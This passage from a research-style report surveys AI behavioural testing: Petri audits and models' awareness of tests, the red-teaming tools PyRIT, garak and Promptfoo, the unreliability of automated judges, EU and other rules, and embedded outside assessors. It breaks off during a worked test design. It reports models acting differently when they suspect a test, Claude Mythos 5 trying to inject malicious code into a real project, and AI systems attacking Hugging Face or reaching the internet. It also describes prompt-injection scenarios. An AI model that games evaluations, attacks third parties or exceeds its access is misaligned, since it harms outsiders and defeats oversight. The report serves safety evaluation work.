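Souly and colleagues found that the open-source version of Petri often produced unrealistic scenarios. The auditor might give the target a suspiciously convenient tool, return an obviously fake result or write messages unlike a real user's. The team therefore built its own scaffold on top of Petri, closely modeled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Sonnet 4.5 had to pick which of two transcripts looked more like a test, it picked the one from the original Petri over the one from the new scaffold 74% of the time.

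Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, addressed the same complaint. It drew on AISI's distinction between suspicion caused by the environment and suspicion caused by the task itself. Testers can usually remove the environmental causes, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. Other causes are part of the task, as when a test of whether a model will abuse access to secrets has to give it that access, however unusual that looks.

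The new version added a realism classifier, a language model that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote existing seeds to give the auditor more background, so that it had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which targets recognised a test by a median of 47.3%, which would take a model from 40% of transcripts to about 21%. The classifier alone cut the rate by 37.2%, and the rewritten seeds alone by 21.7%.

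These figures include only cases in which the target wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. The changes also led some targets to miss the temptations, which Anthropic had often placed later in the conversation, among mundane material, to make them less obvious. A target that misses a temptation will get a good score without having resisted it.

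Version 2.0 also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new seeds cover situations such as several agents colluding, or a model receiving private information that could clear someone of blame. For its new comparison of models, Anthropic ran each seed once with each of two auditors and had judge models from three developers score every transcript. Using several judges makes it less likely that one company's model will skew the results in its own favour.

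Anthropic announced version 3.0 in May 2026. The new version separated the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently. It also came with an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside the scaffold that real users use. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on supports the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The target gets the agent's real system prompt and tool definitions, but the auditor still intercepts most tool calls and makes up the results.

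Anthropic describes Dish as "far more realistic", but its announcement gives no measurement of the improvement. A rival tool, *ANCHOR* (2026), goes further by letting command-line agents carry out real actions. *ANCHOR* also reports that targets often refused to go along with Petri's scenarios. A refusal can be good behaviour, but it ends the test before the tester learns what the agent would have done next.

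Version 3.0 also works with Bloom, a tool for measuring one behaviour in depth. Users of Petri alone write the seeds or choose built-in ones, but with Bloom they describe a behaviour, such as self-preservation, and the tool generates the scenarios and scoring instructions. Different settings produce different scenarios, so Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* tells users to publish the full configuration with their results.

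Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic wanted people to see the results as neutral, which is difficult when a company uses its own test to compare its models with competitors'. AISI's red team now works on Petri with Meridian Labs, so one of the tool's main users helps maintain it.

That upkeep matters because the models under test keep changing. The option for Petri's auditor to write the beginning of a target's reply is now off by default because many leading models no longer allow it. Coverity and OSS-Fuzz had similar trouble with other companies' compilers. Petri's realism filter is also off by default, so users who keep the default settings don't get the full benefit of the work done for version 2.0.

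### Who uses Petri

Petri is readily available, with public code and documentation and a one-line installation. The evidence for the higher levels of adoption is strongest for organisations that build or study models.

Anthropic states that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to *Petri*, a page in an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's release document for Claude Mythos Preview, Petri 2.0 is a smaller, public version of the company's internal audit and is used to compare models from different developers. Another page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, adds that the internal audit now gives models real computer tools in isolated environments, and sometimes copies of Anthropic's code. Anthropic probably learns more about its models from this internal audit than from Petri.

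So Anthropic appears to use Petri regularly, on each new model, though much less often than Google's developers see comments from Tricorder. The evidence for routine use is incomplete because Anthropic's announcements give no equivalent of a fix rate. They also don't mention a Petri score that delayed or blocked a release, so they provide no evidence that Petri is a release gate.

AISI's use is better documented, because Souly and colleagues published their methods and results. The institute used an early version of Petri on Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and the case study covered that model and three others. AISI later applied an expanded set of tests to Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It has therefore used Petri repeatedly, although in a heavily modified form. This use also depends on access to models. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model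 From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Researchers have used Petri to measure the effects of their experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a separate seed and scoring guide for each type of failure. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete harmful help scores 8 to 10.

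*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering a model's training data, with 1,500 audits for each. The fine-tuned models' average scores were very close, ranging from 2.91 to 3.04 on the 10-point scale. Most of the differences involving the study's own method were too small to distinguish from chance.

These studies are good evidence that people have tried Petri on real work. But a researcher may use a tool for one paper and never run it again.

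There is much less evidence of use by companies that only deploy agents. In its announcements, Anthropic names AISI, its own research fellows and scholars at MATS (a research training programme), but no such company. Petri's design also suits researchers better than these companies. A full default audit takes a few hours, which is too long to report results during review, and costs a significant amount in API fees. Users can run just a few seeds, but the built-in ones test for general signs of misalignment, not faults in a particular product. Model providers may also block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

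Gautam and colleagues say that a public body choosing between models would instead need a few repeatable numbers with margins of error, from a tool it can run on its own computers. They built a simpler tool, SimpleAudit, for this purpose and estimate that Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). They have an interest in the comparison, but they also conclude that Petri is better for discovering unexpected behaviour.

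Other leading laboratories also use automated auditing, though not necessarily with Petri. OpenAI has auditing agents that look for misbehaviour in its models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a second-hand news summary. Before releasing Petri, Anthropic also used auditing agents in a joint exercise with OpenAI. Both companies train their own models, so they can respond to a finding by changing the training, whereas a company that buys access to a model can change only the prompt, the scaffold or its choice of model.

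### What a pass means when the model suspects a test

A test is useful only if the model being tested would behave the same way outside it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

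Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found similar awareness in two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Suppose an agent deletes backups without asking in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, a tester who runs it 100 times has a 45% chance of seeing no deletions. In real use, if it never suspected a test, it would delete the backups in one run out of five.

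That is an extreme case, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness affects what its models do. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's results for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of audit transcripts they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

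A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

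The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Such behaviour still shows something the model is willing to do. A pass can be weaker evidence, because it may show only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

Test awareness also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked, a problem static analyzers don't have because code doesn't change when someone inspects it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

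Laboratories seem to have kept auditing their models despite finding that models can recognise the tests. Anthropic and AISI both continued, and put more work into making the tests realistic. OpenAI reports that its newer models detect tests more often, but it still uses auditing agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main safeguard. It recommends relying more on gradual release, monitoring in use and incident handling.

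Companies that deploy agents might react differently, since they have little reason to pay for a test if passing it proves little. But test awareness is probably less of a problem for a company that tests its agent on everyday work than for a laboratory looking for sabotage. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their improved scaffold, most of the models they tested did worse than guessing at telling the results from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, even in the same scaffold. Those were models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising tests.

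## Red-teaming tools for AI applications: PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo

Companies that build applications on someone else's model have cheaper and simpler options than Petri, including PyRIT from Microsoft, garak from NVIDIA, and Promptfoo, from a start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026. All three send hostile input to a model or application, record the replies and automatically judge whether each attack succeeded. They differ in how much the user has to build before the first run and how easily they fit into continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each code change.

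### A toolkit for specialists

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, built PyRIT for its own work. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, explain that it began as a set of one-off scripts. It is now a library of parts that a red teamer assembles into an attack. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its customer assistant will reveal another customer's balance. A tester would do roughly the following:

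1. Connect PyRIT to the assistant.
2. Write down the goal, and either supply the prompts or have a second language model conduct the conversation.
3. Choose "converters", which reword, translate or re-encode each message.
4. Supply a scorer that decides whether a reply gives away a balance. This can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or an LLM judge.
5. Run the attack and read the stored conversations.

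The tester therefore has to know what to look for and how to recognise it. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four open-source scanners and found PyRIT the most customisable, but it needed a lot of prompt writing and had no formal report format. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also listed better reports as future work. Both papers describe 2024 versions. A team could call PyRIT from a CI job, but would have to write its own rule for turning scores into a pass or fail.

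### A scanner with ready-made probes

garak needs much less preparation. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the services on a network by sending messages and analysing the answers. The user names a model or application and chooses which probes to run. Each probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector checks the replies.

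Some detectors use exact checks. For example, one probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Its detector looks the name up in the public package index. Other detectors search for telltale phrases or use a trained classifier. A run produces a log of every prompt and reply, a shorter log of the apparent failures, and a web page that lists the most successful probes first.

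Derczynski and colleagues intended garak for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, and for security teams that check new models. They also suggest running it in a development pipeline, which is feasible because it works from the command line. But a broad scan is expensive to repeat on every change. A scan covering 25 attack categories cost about $15 in a recent test, so a team that makes 20 changes a day would spend about $300 a day.

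The ready-made probes also aren't tailored to an application's purpose. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a reply counts as a failure only if it breaks a policy, which the user has to supply. They add that garak does not test for weak access controls and that treating its results as a benchmark would be "pointless". The bank would learn whether its assistant resists many known attacks, but probably not whether it reveals other customers' balances.

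### A configuration file beside the code

Promptfoo is intended for the developers of the application being tested. They write a configuration file that describes the application and the kinds of attack to try, and they can keep this file with the code. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the tool then generates test cases, saves them in a second file and runs them. Its report groups failures by type and severity, and developers can click on a case to see the exact input and output.

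Promptfoo is the easiest of the three to add to a CI job. Its guide *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* explains how to run red-team tests before a release and set a minimum score. Another guide, *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions*, describes a job that starts when a proposed change edits a prompt. The job runs the same tests on the old and new versions and posts a link to the comparison on the change. Facebook's developers fixed most of Infer's findings when they saw them while a change was under review.

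However, the example job starts only when a file in the prompts folder changes, so it will not run if the provider updates the model or a developer gives the agent a new tool. A scheduled run would cover these cases.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how the security consultancy combined three Promptfoo plugins to test an application's access controls, the rules about what each user may see or do. The application passed 93.33% of the cases. In the rest, it performed an action it should not have. NVISO still advises checking results by hand.

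Promptfoo saves developers from writing each attack themselves, but they still have to decide which failures are real, how many are acceptable and what to fix. None of the three tools solves the problem that Van der Maden and colleagues found, which is how to turn a bad result into a useful change.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran garak three times on each of three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They had both garak's default detectors and an LLM judge label these replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them.

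To estimate which was right, the researchers had another language model check the replies in those 22 categories. One researcher labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with this checker on 93%. The table gives the share of labels that matched the checker's.

| Attack category | garak's default detectors | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Writing malware | 21% | 95% |
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
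| Instructions hidden in documents | 89% | 91% |
| Repeating training data | 88% | 79% |
| All 22 categories | 72% | 89% |

The 2% is so low that the detector and the checker probably defined success differently. The overall figures leave out the three categories in which the detector and judge mostly agreed, and they do not separate false alarms from missed attacks. Even so, a team that relied on the default detectors could badly misjudge its product. Replacing only the detectors with the most room for improvement fixed much of the problem, raising accuracy to 88.6% and adding $1.66 to the cost of a scan.

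Brokman and colleagues had found similar problems in 2024, when they labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% in the worst case. One detector missed a successful attack because it required a colon after a certain word and the reply had none. PyRIT's LLM judges made the fewest errors of the four tools. The two studies are not fully independent, because researchers at Fujitsu carried out both.

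LLM judges vary greatly too. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false positive. Three general-purpose models produced few false positives but caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. A developer who switched judges could therefore see the number of attacks caught change tenfold without any change to the product.

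Combining automated judges can reduce false alarms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used three judges and compared their combined verdict with its team's labels on 600 attack attempts. The combined verdict wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

The 2.3% is a share of failed attacks, so the share of alarms that are false can be much higher. If 20 of 1,000 attacks on a well-defended product succeeded, the developer would see about 15 correct alarms and 23 false ones. About 60% of the alarms would be false, compared with Google's ceiling of 10% for review comments.

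*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which reports the bleakest results, used 6,642 human labels to check four older judges on replies produced by five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore probably exaggerates how often judges err in an ordinary scan.

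The paper also describes how judge errors can inflate the success rates of attacks that try many variations and count as successful if the judge flags any one reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, an attack of this kind appeared most effective but came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

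### What Microsoft automated and what it left to people

Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). (Lopez Munoz and colleagues count more than 100 operations.) The number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team used PyRIT for part of the work.

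| Task | Who or what did it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending many prompts and variations of them | PyRIT | Covers more attacks and helps estimate how often each one works |
| Recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content | LLM judges | They work well on simple cases |
| Judging advice on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons | Subject specialists | LLM judges are less reliable in specialised fields |
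| Choosing which risks to test | Red teamers | The danger depends on what the product can do and who uses it |
| Designing attacks on a whole product | Red teamers | These often combine weaknesses in the model and the surrounding software |
| Assessing replies to users in distress | Red teamers, with guidance from experts | Someone has to judge how a person might take the reply |

In one operation, the team extracted private user data from an application in several steps, using prompts it had written by hand. In another, it found that a video application used an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw. A scan of the model alone would have missed this flaw.

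People also did some of the repetitive work. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The best-documented use of PyRIT is on Phi-3, a family of Microsoft models. The red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing versions of the models for 15 kinds of harm. PyRIT varied the prompts, sent them and scored the replies, while people carried out the more skilled, multi-turn attacks. The developers retrained the models in response, and after several rounds, harmful output had fallen in every category. This process depended on the developers being able to alter the model itself, and six weeks of work suits a major release much better than an everyday code change.

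This is good evidence that a specialist team uses PyRIT regularly. It is weaker evidence of use at other companies, because the team built the tool around its own needs. Microsoft also requires safety approval before release, so the tool's design may not be the only reason the team uses it.

### Evidence of use elsewhere

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, make the largest claims of adoption. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reports that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, 130,000 are active each month, and teams at over 25% of Fortune 500 companies rely on it. These are the vendor's own counts, published to announce its sale. The announcement doesn't define "active", and Promptfoo also runs ordinary quality tests, so some of these developers may never have run an attack. The Fortune 500 figure could mean as little as one team at each of about 125 companies.

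Promptfoo had raised a total of $23.6 million before the sale, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Once the purchase is complete, OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, which could make red-team tests a routine part of Frontier customers' work. The founders promise that Promptfoo will remain open source, and OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends it. But the purchase would give a company that sells models control of a tool that people use to test its competitors' models. Anthropic gave Petri to a nonprofit to avoid similar doubts about neutrality.

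Derczynski and colleagues describe garak's intended users but do not describe any company that runs it routinely. The Fujitsu studies show that researchers can run garak at scale, which is evidence only that people have tried it.

There appears to be no independent evidence that application developers routinely use PyRIT, garak or Promptfoo. Dai and colleagues found adversarial tests in only 5.1% of the agent projects they examined, and did not report how many used any of these three tools. No published study appears to have counted the build pipelines that run them, or measured how often a failed test leads to a fix. Promptfoo would be the easiest to count, because researchers could search public repositories for its configuration file. But Beller and colleagues found that such files can remain after a team stops using a tool, so researchers would also need records of actual runs.

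## Testing required by law or agreed with outsiders

Application developers who don't run adversarial tests by choice might do so if a law, a customer or an insurer required it. Regulators have long required tests of aircraft software, and there is some evidence on what those tests achieve. The EU's strictest testing requirement for AI applies to the companies that train the most powerful models, but not to most companies that build agents on those models.

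### Compulsory tests for aircraft, medical devices and a Mars rover

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. It doesn't require a static analyzer. It sets a coverage target for tests, which is strictest for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down. For that software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage). Suppose the code for reverse thrust contains this line:

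`if (on_ground && reverse_selected) deploy();`

Three tests would meet the target:

| On the ground? | Reverse thrust selected? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deploys |
| Yes | No | Does not deploy |
| No | Yes | Does not deploy |

The first two tests differ only in what the pilot selected, and the first and third differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground. A team required only to run the line of code could stop after the first test. But that test would still pass if a programmer had written "or" instead of "and", and the reversers could then open in flight.

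Some developers thought that meeting the target was expensive and revealed few errors. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) examined this on the software that controlled a satellite's orientation. The extra tests needed to reach the target found important errors that the functional tests had missed, although the study covered only one system.

A coverage target can also lead to tests that serve no other purpose. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues had a program generate tests purely to reach coverage targets, mostly for avionics software. These tests often found fewer planted faults than the same number of random tests. DO-178C guards against this by requiring developers to derive their tests from written requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If they find a gap, they have to work out whether it comes from a missing test, a missing requirement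 or code that has no purpose.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on cybersecurity recommends that medical device makers submit evidence of fuzzing and static analysis when they apply to sell a device. A manufacturer could produce this evidence by running the tools shortly before applying, so approval doesn't show that it uses them routinely.

The best figures on how developers respond to findings they must answer come from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Mars Code* (2014), Gerard Holzmann describes how the lab reviewed the software for the Curiosity rover. Developers had to answer every comment from a colleague and every report from a static analyzer with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss", and a later meeting settled the disputes. Over about 145 reviews, they handled some 10,000 comments and 30,000 tool reports. About 84% of these led to a change in the code, and the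 rate was almost the same for tool reports as for colleagues' comments.

That is higher than Infer's fix rate at Facebook. But Holzmann helped design the process, and the developers already had a strong reason to fix faults, since nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. The rule may have helped because it required an answer to each report. By contrast, some of Coverity's customers had put off upgrading the tool because they needed a clean result.

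### The EU's duty to test the most powerful models

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest testing requirements for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

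A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives providers one way to show that they comply. A company that signs it decides in advance what level of risk it would accept. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office, the regulator within the European Commission, a report with its evaluation results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It normally also has to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot find qualified ones.

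Under these rules, the team that couldn't decide what to do about a groundedness score of 0.5 would have had to decide beforehand. However, the company sets its own limits, and it can decline to sign, as Meta did, though it would then have to show compliance in some other way.

The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Four months is too short to judge what enforcement has changed. The Act also cannot explain why laboratories began such testing, because METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models without taking payment.

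### Why most agent builders fall outside it

Article 55 covers models, but an agent that a company builds on someone else's model is a system. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its assistant will reveal a customer's balance has written prompts and connected tools, but it hasn't provided a general-purpose model.

Training the model further would rarely change this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. If the bank trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents, it would use about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.003% of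 the threshold.

The Act can still apply to the bank, depending on how it uses its agent. Uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Mills adds that a company takes on a provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. An assistant that decides on loans would be covered by these rules, but one that only answers questions about balances probably would not.

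These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the deadline for most of them to 2 December 2027. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment postponed them without fixing them. Even after the deadline, most providers will check their own compliance, without an outside body.

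China has a more exact standard for generative AI services offered to the public. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The last limit prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. The standard covers political content as well as safety. It mainly concerns what a model writes, so it wouldn't detect an agent that deletes a customer's backups.

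### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Laboratories used to give outsiders access mainly to nearly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the attack.

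In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. No law required this, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. But both companies were under public pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and both made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The update also announces that METR staff have begun work inside Anthropic.

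OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved four organisations. The table shows what the assessors at the two companies are examining.

| Assessor | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, with access similar to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures its own tests may have missed |
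| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |

The embedded assessments at OpenAI are temporary investigations by specialists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Such investigations could show that a test OpenAI runs on every model is weak, but they don't replace that kind of test.

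### Who decides what the assessors can publish

An assessor's finding puts pressure on a company only if someone outside can learn of it. OpenAI's terms, set out in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), gave the company the right to review and approve what assessors published. It offered to pay assessors but did not make payment depend on what they found.

The newer terms are better for assessors. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

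In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the assessors' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. The article reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. According to one researcher, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

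*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR was free to disagree with the company publicly on this point.

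The second publication, METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help rival developers. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

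A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the facts a laboratory most wants to keep secret can be the same ones that bear on a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Because there are no agreed standards or legislation for independent reviews, the companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

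A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it chooses. Anthropic turned down AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same month it promised evaluators deeper access.

### Reviews that can hold back a model

OpenAI has also made a review compulsory for its own staff before a model moves from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes three stages: research in closed-off environments, use by employees, and release to the public. The review is a gate like those described for software, but the company writes the requirements and decides whether a model has met them.

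OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop work after an incident, but not that it would do so after a failed test.

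### Customers, certifiers and insurers

Companies that build agents are more likely to face pressure to test from the agents' buyers and insurers. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it and to stop using systems that don't meet the memorandum's minimum requirements. These rules cover systems that agencies buy as well as those they build, so a supplier may need test results to win a contract.

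Certificates differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can be certified without showing how a particular agent behaves. AIUC-1, a newer standard from a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, requires an outside party to run adversarial tests at least every three months. A team that changes its agent 20 times a day could make more than 1,000 changes between tests.

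Insurers could also reduce the pressure to test. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that refuses to cover damage caused by an AI agent has little reason to ask how the customer tested the agent.

These documents are evidence of what buyers and insurers ask for. There appear to be no published figures on how many agent builders run tests because of them or how often a failed test leads to a fix.

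### Tests that lead to changes and tests run for the file

The case for requiring a test is strongest when it benefits someone other than the person who has to run it. If an agent leaks a stranger's data, the stranger suffers most of the harm, while the developer has to pay for the tests and perhaps delay the release. A faster tool with fewer false alarms would reduce this burden but wouldn't give the developer much more reason to test.

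The high rate of safety testing under Microsoft's approval board fits this argument, as does the developer who would use risk templates only if they were mandatory. But neither case includes a comparison with similar teams that had no such rule, and filling in a template because it is mandatory may not make a product any safer.

The opposing argument is that people who have to produce a result will look for the easiest way to produce it. The clearest experimental evidence is the generated tests that reached their coverage targets but found few faults, although a program wrote them, not a reluctant engineer. A more direct example comes from the tester in China whose boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, but this is only one person's account. AI tests may be especially easy to pass this way, because a developer can choose mild scenarios or a judge that misses most successful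 attacks.

The effect of a testing rule may depend on what it requires companies to record. If a company has to show only that it carried out adversarial testing, a weak test is enough to comply. Requiring it to list each finding and its response would at least let outsiders see which problems it did not address. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model it was about to release for anyone to download and modify. It changed its method in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

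## A worked design: a behavioural test that runs on every change to an agent

A company that agrees to test its agent on every change must also decide how often to run each test and which results should hold up a change. The design below, an illustration with invented numbers, is for an office agent that reads a user's email and can send files from the user's folders. Editing the agent's prompt, adding a tool or switching to a new model could each lead it to send a file to the wrong person.

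The suite has 50 scenarios, each set in a simulated mailbox. In one, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. In another, the user asks the agent to send a contract to Sam, but the address book lists two Sams, one outside the company, so the agent should ask which one the user means. A few scenarios contain ordinary requests that the agent should carry out, so it can't pass by refusing everything. A script checks the log of sent files, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent misled the user about what it sent.

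### One run of each scenario

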